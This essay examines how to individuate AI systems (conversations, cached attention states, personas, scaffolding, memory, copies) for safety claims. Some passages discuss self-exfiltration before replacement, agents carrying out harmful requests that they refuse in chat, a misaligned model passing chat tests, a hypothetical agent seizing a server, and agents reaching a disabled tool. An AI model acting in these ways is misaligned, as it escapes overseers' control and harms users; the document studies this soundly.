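In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Jonathan Birch argues that nothing persists through a conversation. Ten messages may go to ten data centres, and in his view only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes may help each new doctor but don't make the doctors one person. Birch calls the user's impression that someone is there throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion". He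 doesn't rule out consciousness in a single forward pass or a physical implementation.

*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the doctors are a poor comparison, because each has a different brain and has had many experiences that the notes leave out. A fairer version would give every doctor exactly the same brain state and history of experience. It is then much less obvious that the patient is seeing a different doctor. The reply is most convincing to someone who already accepts Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whatever causes it.

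Birch also argues that the model's internal state at one step only loosely determines its state at the next, because the software picks tokens at random. The essay answers with the example of a person who lists possible activities, gives each a probability and promises to do whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, nobody thinks a different person takes it. The answer is sound as far as it goes, because chance enters the calculation only through the chosen token. Once that token is in the text, the next state no longer depends on chance.

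Beckmann and Butlin give a more technical answer to Birch. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads (components that look back over earlier text) computes a key, which indicates what kind of information is available at that position, and a value, which contains the information. The server caches both. At later tokens, the head forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these connections between positions "attention streams".

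They count them for Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. When it predicts the token at position 101, it can draw on 8 heads in each of 80 layers at 100 earlier positions:

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

Each stream carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the steps of a conversation have a much richer connection than Birch allows.

They also argue that some of what passes along the streams resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

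If the service switches to another model after "His hunger", the new model can't use the old keys and values, because they only work with the weights that produced them. It processes the text again from the beginning and builds its own cache. It may then plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin imagine it writing "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They think this amounts to replacing nearly all the model's mental states at once, so the conversation has contained two minds, one after the other. This is their main argument for virtual instances over threads.

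A move between servers usually also involves rebuilding the cache, because storing and sending it takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. But if the same model rebuilds it, the new cache is almost identical to the old one and still contains the plan for "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin allow two readings. Either a new virtual instance starts on each server by repeating its predecessor's calculations, or a single instance continues and the servers occasionally reconstruct its internal state. They say less about how to choose between these readings than about why a change of model is worse.

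### Personas

Virtual instances also have a problem with coherence, because a model's character can change mid-conversation. Chalmers reports that people write to him about a conscious being they believe they have drawn out of a chatbot through long conversations. He calls this type of character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who pushed a model towards Aura-like behaviour by repeatedly asking about its own experience. As the conversation went on, the model's internal activity moved steadily away from a pattern typical of a helpful assistant. When the researchers held it near that pattern, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

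Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of values and traits that can be recognised again. They add two candidates to the list:

- On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. If the helpful assistant turns into Aura, a second mind has taken its place.
- On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, wherever that persona appears. Aura today and Aura in another conversation next week are the same mind.

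On the instance-persona view, the new mind begins with full access to the old one's memories, since the cache covers the whole conversation. This is awkward because people don't usually count a drastic change of personality as a replacement. Most philosophers think Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, remained the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the comparison depends on Gage keeping the same body, and that keeping the same body matters less for something that moves between servers.

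The model-persona view fits the reaction of a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and feels that Aura has come back. But no memory connects the two conversations, and two Auras active at once could hold contradictory beliefs. The view also requires personas to be regions of the model's internal activity separated by gaps. The evidence so far comes mainly from small open models. Lu and colleagues had three of them play 275 roles and found that a few dimensions explained most of the differences between roles. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, and 19 did in Llama 3.3 70B. This shows that the roles have a simple structure, but a smooth gradient with no gaps could produce the same result.

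In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes a character from whatever has it. A reader may recognise a text as typical of Claude without knowing which model or conversation produced it. A good parody can be recognisable too, just as listeners can recognise a guitarist's style in another musician's solo. Loi's distinction is a reason not to treat separate conversations as one system just because they share a persona.

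A boundary based on information flow wouldn't join them either, because the fixed weights they share carry no information between them. Within one conversation, the change from assistant to Aura resembles a change between the two phases that Beck and Ramstead's program labelled in the Lorenz attractor.

### What the cached results add

The figure of 64,000 streams sounds like a lot of information, but it needs checking against the definition. Let T be the full sequence of tokens, W the weights and K the cached keys and values. The server computes K from T and W, so anyone who has both can compute K as well:

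H(K | T,W) = 0

Given the weights W and the text T, the cache K therefore adds no Shannon information about any variable X, including the next token and everything after it. Formally, I(X;K | T,W) = 0.

The streams in the example contain about 8.2 million numbers (64,000 × 128), which take up 131 million bits if the server stores each in 16 bits. But Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can specify one token and 1,700 bits can specify all hundred. Given the weights, the entropy of the cache is therefore at most 1,700 bits.

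The result depends on T being complete, including the system prompt, tool results and any reasoning that the service hides from the customer, so the text on her screen is usually not enough. Rounding also makes the cache depend slightly on the batch and the type of processor. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size barely changes a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, which supports Beckmann and Butlin's assumption that a server can rebuild the cache faithfully. The small variation that T doesn't determine is information about the server and its other customers, so it doesn't contribute to the continuity of this conversation.

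This weakens one step in the reply to Birch. Beckmann and Butlin write that attention streams carry far richer connections than the transcript could preserve. That is true of the transcript alone, because someone without the weights couldn't reconstruct the plan for "rabbit", but Birch mentioned both the transcript and the weights, which together are enough to reconstruct it. Beckmann and Butlin rely on this themselves when they argue that a conversation survives a change of server, since the new server has only the transcript and the weights to rebuild the cache from.

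But Birch can't use the calculation to show that nothing persists. If a person's brain were deterministic, its state today would be a function of its state at birth and everything that had affected it since. Given a record of both, the person's memories would add no Shannon information, but nobody would conclude that people have no memories or don't last from one day to the next. The calculation shows that the cache is redundant given the record, and a redundant state can still connect one moment to another.

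An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that editing the cache can change a model's persona even when the text stays the same. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had become Aura-like and shifted the cached values for its earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards the helpful assistant, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a "language model" ten times out of ten afterwards. On 12 further questions, its average score for Aura-like behaviour fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary.

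After the edit, the cache is no longer a function of the text and the weights, so the earlier equation doesn't apply. If a coin toss decided whether to make the edit, and the answers were always as clear as in this experiment, the cache would carry one bit about the answer that the text and the weights don't. As with the two checkpoints, this extra information exists only if the cause varies, which here means that the edit is sometimes made and sometimes not.

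Shannon's measure also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. In many encryption systems, the public key mathematically determines the secret key, but nobody can compute the secret key from it in practice. Similarly, the plan for "rabbit" is already fixed at the line break, but someone who reads only the text doesn't see the word until the end of the line. Some safety researchers therefore train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, even though that activity adds no Shannon information beyond the text and weights.

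The same equation holds for the old model's cache with the old weights and for the new model's cache with the new weights. It also holds when the same model moves to another server. If the new server rebuilds the cache, only the text reaches it from the earlier calculation, whether or not the model has changed. Given the weights, the text is then a Markov blanket between the conversation's past and its future. So Beckmann and Butlin's reason for treating the two moves differently is that the rebuilt states resemble the old ones only when the model stays the same. That may be a good reason in a theory of minds, but the amount of leakage doesn't depend on this resemblance.

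The leak does depend on whether the choice of model is inside the boundary. Suppose a router tosses a fair coin at every step to choose which of the two checkpoints handles the note. Infiltration is 1 bit per step if W is outside, because the observer can't predict the next context, and zero if W is inside. A boundary around the thread, including whichever model is running, can therefore be clean, but this doesn't show whether it contains one mind or two that take turns.

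The travel agency's choice between instance and thread depends on what it wants to track. A promise to the customer that she won't have to fly before noon belongs to the thread, because it has to still hold if the model changes. A laboratory's finding that the assistant protects passenger data covers only the model the laboratory tested, so the agency has to check the virtual instances separately.

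## Scaffolding, tools and memory stores

Whether the travel agency tracks threads or virtual instances, it has to decide which attached components belong to the system. Suppose the booking assistant uses a private scratch file for its to-do list, a company booking database that it shares with the agency's staff, a web search tool, and a second language model that checks each draft reply for mistakes.

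Researchers' terms don't settle whether the scratch file is part of the agent. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls a memory external if it lies outside the model's parameters or state, even when the agent writes to it. The file is then external to the model but could still be part of the agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), which formally treats an agent as something that receives queries and returns answers, counts files, database rows and even permissions as part of the environment's state.

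Two more systematic criteria are who can change a component and whether including it makes the system better at predicting its own future.

### Control and coupling

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) suggests using "controllability and coupling" to decide whether something belongs to the agent or its environment. Wikipedia belongs to the environment because other people may edit it unexpectedly, but an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as the agent's memory. Similarly, running code in the agent's own virtual environment counts as internal reasoning, while running it on an outside machine is an external action.

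Coupling is how much parts that work together depend on each other. Some agents use one prompt to propose ideas and another to evaluate them. Sumers and colleagues consider the two prompts parts of one agent if they depend on each other and their designer wrote them as a pair. If each is useful on its own, it may make more sense to call them two agents.

By these rules the scratch file is inside the booking assistant, while the database and the web are outside. The checker would be inside if it were a prompt written specifically for this assistant's drafts, but outside if it were a general moderation model that the agency also uses for its email.

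*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adopts the control criterion but changes it, defining the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. The original criterion, from Sumers and colleagues, is whether anyone other than the agent can change the component. The booking database, which both the assistant and the staff can edit, is therefore part of the environment under the original criterion but not under the survey's definition.

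The two also disagree about the checker. Ke and colleagues treat a second language model that acts as a judge as part of the environment, because the agent doesn't control its outputs. But if one model both writes and checks, they describe a single, unified system. Replacing the model behind the checking prompt could therefore move the checker out of the system, even if all its verdicts stayed the same.

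Control can't be the only criterion, because the assistant can't modify its own weights, and they would then not count as part of it. Ke and colleagues avoid this result by applying their definition only to "external" modules, but the definition is supposed to determine which modules are external. Sumers and colleagues raise a similar problem with their example of a shopping assistant that has three long-term memories. The assistant can write to its record of past customers, but it can only read its list of items for sale and its own code. The paper calls all three the agent's memory, although the shop's staff presumably update the list.

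Using coupling to draw the boundary includes the weights again, since the assistant can do nothing without them. But the same argument would also include a booking assistant's database, since that assistant can do very little without it.

Coupling also varies over time. Hu and colleagues describe some systems that retrieve from memory only at the start of a task and others that retrieve repeatedly. If the booking assistant reads its notes once and someone then edits them, the edit has no effect until the next task, because during the task the assistant is coupled to the copy in its context rather than to the file.

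Researchers can measure an agent's dependence on a component by removing it and seeing how much more internal memory the agent needs. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) do this with simple learning programs, not language models, in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. If Alice folds a page to mark her place, she can later infer from the fold that she once saw the page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation.

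In Martin and colleagues' main experiment, programs learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible shortest path. Over 30 runs per setting, a program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the path earned more reward than one with 64 that couldn't. The researchers conclude that the environment served as memory, though part of the benefit may have come simply from the path showing the way to the goal. Either way, the experiment measures how much the program relied on a path that stayed outside it, so a component can serve as memory even if we don't count it as part of the agent.

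### Write access that is partial or revocable

Suppose the assistant may add notes to a customer's record but not change her fare. Staff can edit both. An administrator withdraws the assistant's write access at six every evening.

If a component counts as part of the agent whenever the agent can modify it, the notes are part of the assistant, but the fare in the same record isn't, because the assistant can't modify it. At six, when the assistant can no longer modify the notes, they stop being part of it, although it still reads them and their text hasn't changed. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* counts permissions as part of the environment, so a variable outside the agent would determine the agent's boundary.

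Requiring exclusive control avoids the sudden change at six, because staff could edit the notes all day anyway. But it leaves almost nothing inside the boundary, since the administrator can probably edit the scratch file, the prompt and the control code too. It would be reasonable to ignore an administrator who edits the file once a year but count a colleague who edits it every hour. Someone then has to decide how much outside editing to allow, as they do with leakage.

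The exclusive control criterion has a worse consequence for safety, because it does not depend on whether an agent is entitled to the control it has. An assistant that broke into a company's server and locked everyone else out would have made the server part of itself. That might accurately describe what the assistant controls, but other AI systems instructed to respect its boundary would then be protecting stolen property.

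Sumers and colleagues allow practitioners to replace their criterion with any framing that is consistent and useful for their work. For the customer's record, it may be most useful to write down who can change each field, and when, instead of deciding whether the record is inside or outside the boundary.

### Predicting its own future

The other criterion is the autonomy score of Krakauer and colleagues, I(S′;S). They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living things without knowing what life there looks like.

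The chain rule for mutual information divides everything that the present state of the system and its environment reveals about S′ in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

In the first line, everything the system can predict about itself counts toward the system, and this is the autonomy score A\*. The rest is attributed to the environment and is called the leak. In the second line, the environment is credited first, and the system's share is the smaller quantity A, which includes only what the environment couldn't have predicted.

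The shared-note example shows how far the two divisions can differ. If the assistant consists of the context alone, the present state of the world provides 1 bit of information about the context's next state, which is all there is to know. The first division attributes 0.531 bits to the assistant and 0.469 to its environment. The second attributes the whole bit to the environment, because the context contains no information about its own future that isn't already in the note.

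When the note is inside the boundary, the present state provides 1.108 bits of information about the next state of the note and context together. The current note and context contribute 1.000 bit of this and the user contributes 0.108 bits, whichever is counted first.

The system's share can also be larger when it is counted second. Suppose the database holds an encrypted bit and the assistant holds a random one-time key. Neither alone provides any information about the decrypted bit that will appear in the context, but together they determine it. The assistant contributes zero bits to predicting it by A\* and one bit by A. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers are working on finer divisions that separate shared, unique and joint contributions, which would remove this ambiguity.

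An engineer who looked only at a log of the context would miss the note's influence. The log looks complete because, given the present context, earlier contexts add nothing to a prediction of the next one. Krakauer and colleagues call this property sufficiency and prove that every informationally closed system has it. The converse is false, since the context has this property but isn't closed, because the environment supplies 0.469 bits.

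### Why the score favours the largest system

The search that Krakauer and colleagues propose enlarges the system until this score stops rising, and the chain rule shows why the score never falls. If D is the part to be added, the new score is

I(S′,D′;S,D) = I(S′;S) + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S)

Mutual information is never negative, so neither of the last two terms can lower the score. In the shared-note example, the middle term is zero, and the last term is 0.469 bits when the note is added and 0.108 bits when the user is added. Each gain equals the leak that the larger boundary absorbs, so the score rises from 0.531 to 1.000 and then to 1.108.

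The stopping rule does work for a private scratch file. Suppose that at each step, with probability 0.2, the assistant tosses a coin and writes the result in its note, and the user has no effect on the note. The context alone still scores 0.531 and the context with the note still scores 1.000, but the user's bit now adds nothing. The procedure therefore stops with the assistant and its file inside the boundary and the user outside, as most people would want.

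Staff and customers change the records in the booking database, so including these people also improves prediction, just as including the user did in the original example. Even irrelevant records raise the score. If one bit in another customer's record flips one time in ten, including it adds 0.531 bits because its current value helps predict its next one, although it never affects this conversation.

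The web search tool can be divided into its code and the web pages it searches. The code is fixed and known, so it has no entropy and adds nothing to the score. The pages add a great deal, whether or not the assistant reads them, because their current contents predict their future contents. A checker adds nothing if its verdict follows entirely from a draft that is still in the assistant's context. If the checker also consults live fares, its verdict carries new information about the next draft and raises the score.

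| Component | Control and coupling (Sumers and colleagues) | Environment is what the agent cannot modify (Ke and colleagues) | Does adding it raise the self-prediction score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private scratch file | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| Shared booking database | Outside, because staff can edit it | Not environment, because the assistant can edit it | Yes, including irrelevant records |
| Web search tool | Outside | Outside | The fixed code no, the web pages yes |
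| Second model as checker | Inside if it and the assistant depend on each other | Outside | Only if its verdict adds information |

An obvious correction is to adjust the score for size. But size can mean several things, and three simple corrections to the score pick three different systems:

| Score | Context alone | Context and note | Context, note and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, I(S′;S) | 0.531 | 1.000 | **1.108** |
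| Divided by the number of variables | **0.531** | 0.500 | 0.369 |
| Divided by the entropy of the next state, H(S′) | 0.531 | **0.681** | 0.449 |
| Divided by all the information available from system and environment, I(S′;S,E) | 0.531 | 0.903 | **1.000** |

Dividing by entropy gives the most natural result here, but it can also reward adding an unrelated part that never changes. For example, the position of a switch in another building that someone set at random years ago and never touches is an unknown bit that predicts itself perfectly. Adding the switch to the context and note raises this score from 0.681 to 0.810. Another option is to keep the raw score and stop adding parts when the next gain is small. A minimum gain of 0.2 bits would include the note and exclude the user, while a minimum of 0.1 would include both.

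Krakauer and colleagues could accept all three systems. They think individuality comes in degrees and that individuals can contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles. They acknowledge that the choice of time scale is critical, and hope the search will show which variables and time scales work best. Nested individuals make sense in biology, but the travel agency needs to know which of the nested systems the laboratory tested.

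### The same model in different scaffolding

Safety researchers often test a model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers poorly predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. They compare these tests to psychological questionnaires, which are valid only if, for example, people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way.

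In one of their examples, a questionnaire states that a model's developers will replace it tomorrow and that it has the access it needs to copy itself elsewhere, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same situation would receive a fire safety policy, a list of files, chat messages about lunch, and an email announcing a software update. It would have to work out that the update concerned it, and nobody would ask it to choose between copying itself and staying put.

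Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases:

- An agent's inputs are longer and messier than a short description.
- Its outputs can be sequences of real actions, not just a choice from a list.
- It receives feedback and adapts over many steps.
- Its scaffolding changes how it processes information, by adding memory or prompting it to plan.

They support each difference with earlier experiments. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on the Game of 24, a mathematical puzzle, from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. On a set of machine learning tasks, another raised the share of solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview that beat the median human from 13.6 to 59.1 per cent. These results show that scaffolding changes a system's abilities, but not that it changes its inclinations.

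The evidence about inclinations is more relevant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who found much the same for browser agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

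Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open. Some of the evidence comes from models several generations old, such as GPT-4 and o1-preview. The comparisons between chats and agents show only that a good answer in a chat doesn't guarantee good behaviour as an agent. Questionnaires could still carry some information about that behaviour. Ruling that out would require testing many models both ways and checking whether the rankings agree.

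Rodionov has more recent evidence, from October 2026, on how much scaffolding matters when the model stays the same. One set of tests used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Rodionov ran two OpenAI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in four kinds of scaffolding:

- The baseline told the agent to continue until it had completed the task.
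- "Stop-and-report" changed only that instruction. It told the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure. No human read the reports, and a script simply told the agent to continue.
- "Controlled reset" also had the script restart a level after a lost game, instead of leaving this to the model.
- A specialised scaffold organised the agent's observations by level and attempt, and required it to keep a written description of how the game worked.

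The scores combine how many levels the agent completed with how few actions it needed compared with a human reference. Each score is the average of three complete runs, except the last, which averages two.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Controlled reset | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
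| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

At the lowest effort setting, the specialised scaffold nearly doubled the score. At extra high effort, GPT-5.5 with the specialised scaffold did about as well as GPT-5.6-sol with the baseline. None of the scaffolds supplied extra rules or solutions. The baseline agent already had the instruction to restart after losing, so the third scaffold only moved that decision from the model to the script. That change alone closed between 34 and 60 per cent of the gap between stop-and-report and the specialised scaffold.

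Better scaffolding also used more computation. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised scaffold cost almost seven times as much as the baseline by Rodionov's measure. The experiments can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computation. Not every change helped on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks, stop-and-report changed the average score by between −1.5 and +2.3 percentage points.

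In a separate maze test, Rodionov gave some agents seven tutorial mazes before the scored one, all in the same conversation and workspace. With the baseline scaffold, the tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score at high effort from 50.9 to 46.7 per cent, but raised GPT-5.6-sol's at extra high effort from 60.4 to 62.6 per cent. An agent can therefore perform worse with a full memory store than with an empty one, even if everything in the store is relevant.

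Rodionov measured performance, so the results don't show how often a change of scaffolding makes an agent less safe. But if one instruction can change how well an agent plays a game, a laboratory can't assume that the agent's refusals will survive a similar change.

### What a safety claim covers

Suppose the model refused 80 of the 98 attempts to extract passenger data that the booking assistant resisted in the laboratory's test, and the checker blocked the other 18. The agency then switches off the checker. The agent hasn't changed by Ke and colleagues' definition, because the checker was only part of its environment, but the system now resists only 80 of those attempts.

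A safety claim should therefore specify every component that could change the result, whether or not anyone counts it as part of the agent. The laboratory can check whether a component matters by changing it and repeating the test. The number of runs grows quickly if the laboratory tests every combination. Three versions of each of the four components make 81 combinations, and 100 attempts at each would take 8,100 runs.

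The control criterion is useful here after all. The agency can freeze whatever only it can change, such as the instructions, the control code and the choice of checker, and list the exact versions in the claim. It can't freeze the web or a database that staff and customers edit all day, so the laboratory has to vary these during the test, for example by planting hostile text in a customer's record. The scratch file needs both treatments. The agency can start it empty, but the test has to last long enough for the assistant to fill it.

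Model developers have a harder task because they don't write most of the scaffolding their customers use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety training within one scaffold may not carry over to another. A developer can test a model in several scaffolds and limit its claims to similar ones, but someone still has to judge what counts as similar.

A list of a system's components can be wrong even when it seems complete. Rodionov disabled web search for his agents and restricted their internet access, but a search tool remained available through another service. He discovered this by comparing the agents' logged actions with what he believed they could do. The agents had tried to use the tool in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and he excluded all five affected blocks of results.

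## Identical copies and groups of agents

The travel agency could list every component and still not know how many systems it is running. A thousand customers may be using the same weights, instructions and scaffolding at once, and someone has to decide whether to count that as one system or a thousand. The agency might also assign ten agents to one conference trip, and those ten could together form a larger system.

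### Telling two copies apart

Suppose two customers separately send the booking assistant the same words, and the server always picks the most probable token. Their conversations, two virtual instances of one model, then contain the same text. The text alone can't show whether there are two conversations or one listed twice. Zarncke's program merges identically behaving solar panels for the same reason.

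An experimenter can tell the conversations apart by changing one. If she replaces "Friday" with "Saturday" in one and the other still discusses Friday, the conversations are separate.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) builds a theory of individuals on this test. According to the November preprint, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction. The longer proofs need an independent check, but a reader can verify the central one by hand.

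The theory is about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by one fixed rule, each cell responding only to cells near it. They have no randomness and no membranes or other built-in edges. Shannon's measures need probabilities, which a single deterministic run doesn't have, so Doubrovinski uses Kolmogorov complexity, where K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If x is an exact copy of y, K(x|y) is tiny, because the program only has to print its input. If x is a random string unrelated to y, K(x|y) is about as long as x.

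The basic object is a window, a finite set of cells at one moment. The experimenter overwrites the window with some pattern δ and lets the rule run on. Let v be whatever then appears in a later window, and let z be everything she knew beforehand, including the rule, the two times and the undisturbed surroundings. Three definitions use a threshold of k bits:

- A window transmits to a later one if a program of at most k bits can locate the later window from z and if, for at least three quarters of all patterns δ, K(δ | z,v) ≤ k. Someone who sees the later window can then reconstruct the disturbance with at most k bits of help.
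- A window is separated from a later one if, for at least three quarters of all δ, the later window reveals at most k bits about the disturbance: I(δ : v | z) ≤ k.
- A lineage is a series of windows, one per time step, in which neighbouring contents determine each other up to k bits and every window transmits to all later ones.

Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given moment if one transmits to the other, directly or through intermediaries. For windows that hold more than about 2k bits, transmission and separation cannot both occur. It is possible for neither to occur, because only part of a disturbance may get across.

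The locating program must be short, because otherwise someone could pick cells one by one from wherever traces of a pattern had ended up and call the collection its descendant. Doubrovinski also requires descendants to be connected, because half of one copy and half of another can together contain everything about the parent.

The main example is the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. A square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four lineages, which travel north, south, east and west. They are separate by step q. At every later step that is a power of two, each lineage contains an exact copy of the original pattern.

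The threshold k matters little here. The parent contains q² bits, and the four lineages count as four individuals for any k from a fixed constant up to nearly q², which is close to 10,000 bits for a pattern of 100 by 100 cells. In the shared-note example, by contrast, moving the tolerated leak from 0.11 to 0.1 bits changed the answer. Doubrovinski treats the length of the range over which a split survives as a degree of individuality, so nobody has to defend one exact value. But the paper doesn't calculate the constants, which could leave no workable k in a small system and certainly leave none in a world of three bits.

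### Why the test needs both information and intervention

By comparing two pairs of automata, Doubrovinski proves that neither information about a run nor a record of which interventions have effects is enough by itself.

In the first pair of automata, each cell holds two bits, a and b. Nothing changes in the first automaton, while in the second, a stays in place and b moves one cell to the right at every step. Both start with two copies of the same pattern in the a bits and with every b bit at zero. The two runs are identical, and the copies never move. But if an experimenter writes a message into the b bits of the left-hand copy, it stays there in the first automaton and travels to the right-hand copy in the second. Any criterion that uses only the original run must therefore give the same answer for both automata, whatever measure of information it applies. Critch's infiltration would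 also be zero for both if the modeller considered only this history, because there would be no uncertainty for the environment to reduce.

In the second pair, each cell holds several bits. One automaton moves the contents of every cell one place to the right, unchanged. The other first reduces the contents to a single bit that records whether the number of 1s was odd, then moves the result one place to the right. If the starting pattern contains only values that this reduction leaves alone, the runs again look identical. The record of effects is also identical, because a disturbance can make a difference in the same places in both automata. But less of the disturbance arrives in the second automaton. If a pattern covers ten cells of eight bits each, a disturbance can carry 80 bits, and only 10 of them survive the reduction. The moving pattern is a lineage in the first automaton, but it isn't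 one in the second unless k is close to 70.

This shows that a criterion needs both ingredients, though Doubrovinski's way of combining them may not be the only one, and the paper doesn't claim that it is.

### What recoding leaves unchanged

Recoding the shared note as N = M XOR U moved the boundary earlier, so it matters which recodings leave this theory's results unchanged. Doubrovinski proves that the results don't depend on the choice of programming language or on any computable isomorphism of the intervention structure, apart from a constant shift in the thresholds. The intervention structure is the set of cells and the states that an experimenter can independently give each one. A computable isomorphism may rearrange the cells in any way that a program can calculate, and may rename each cell's states, as long as it preserves the dynamics. The one exception is the rule that descendants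 must be of nearly minimal size, which can give a different result where that minimum jumps as k changes. The theory needs no notion of distance, because it defines neighbours by which cells affect which.

Replacing M with N isn't a recoding of this kind, because it mixes two cells. Setting the user's bit while holding N fixed also changes the note. The theorem therefore leaves the recoding objection unanswered but narrows it to the question of which things can be set independently. Doubrovinski says that information can't determine this and that it is "part of what is given". For software, this is fairly uncontroversial, since an engineer can overwrite one file and leave the others alone, and no file holds N.

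The theory also takes the rule, the thresholds and the initial window as given. Doubrovinski avoids choosing a window by considering all of them at once, but this produces a nested structure of parts within parts rather than a list of individuals. A further condition, autonomy, is meant to pick out the preferred windows. A window is autonomous if disturbances inside it reach some later window in full, while disturbances in the collar of cells around it hardly do. This is the closest the paper comes to a boundary in Critch's sense. Under the parity rule, autonomy selects nothing, because every window of the same shape scores the same. Nobody has yet found a rule with self-repairing membranes under which autonomy provably selects what the membranes enclose. The theory can therefore count the copies of a pattern that someone has already identified, but it has not been shown to find the pattern's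 boundary.

### Two conversations with one model

Doubrovinski doesn't discuss language models, so applying the definitions to conversations goes beyond the paper and requires some simplifications. Suppose the engineer fixes all random choices, treats the weights and code as the rule, and ignores the constants. Conversation A so far consists of one customer message that carries 100 bits, and conversation B contains the same message.

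If A and B have separate memories, nothing the engineer writes into A changes B. No bits reach B, so the two conversations are separate at every threshold, even though their texts are identical.

Now suppose the two conversations share a memory store. The assistant makes a note of A's message, and B reads the note. If the note records only the preferred day of the week, at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits reach B and at least 97.2 are missing, so there are still two individuals for any k from 3 to 97. If the store keeps the whole message, all 100 bits reach B, and the conversations belong to one individual. Whether sharing a store merges two conversations therefore depends on how much of one the store carries into the other.

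The result also depends on the length of the time step, because a lineage may take in at most k bits of new content per step. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, one token from the customer can add 17 bits, so k must be at least 17 if a step is one token. That still leaves a wide range of k in which the store with the day of the week joins nothing. But if a whole message arrives in one step, k must be about 100, and the definitions then can't distinguish two 100-bit conversations.

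The weights raise a similar problem. If the engineer counts them as part of each conversation's contents, overwriting A's contents also overwrites B's weights, and the two conversations are no longer separated. Doubrovinski assumes that the rule is known, so nothing the rule supplies counts as the individual's own. This assumption fits the weights as long as nobody retrains the model.

Transmission in one direction is enough to join two lineages, so a backup server that continuously mirrors a conversation would belong to the same individual even if it never affects the conversation, which looks wrong for engineering purposes.

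The definitions work better for branching. Some chat programs let a user go back to an earlier message and continue from there in a second conversation. A change made before the branch affects both continuations, but a change made afterwards affects only one. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, shipbuilders replace a ship's planks one at a time and build a second ship from the old ones. Doubrovinski likewise treats this as one individual splitting into two, with no further fact about which ship is the original. The same answer fits the process that keeps running after a scheduler copies it to another server.

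### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The ten agents on the conference trip raise the opposite problem. An engineer can easily show that they are ten, but people often describe such a group as more than the sum of its parts. Partial information decomposition is an attempt to measure this. It divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

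Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) is available only from the two together.

The standard example of synergy is XOR, and a light that shows whether two coins match is XOR with its outputs reversed. Neither coin alone gives any information about the light, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. If both coins always showed the same face, and the light showed that face too, the whole bit would be redundant. Two copies that always behave identically can therefore supply only redundant information, although an experimenter who changed one of them would count two systems.

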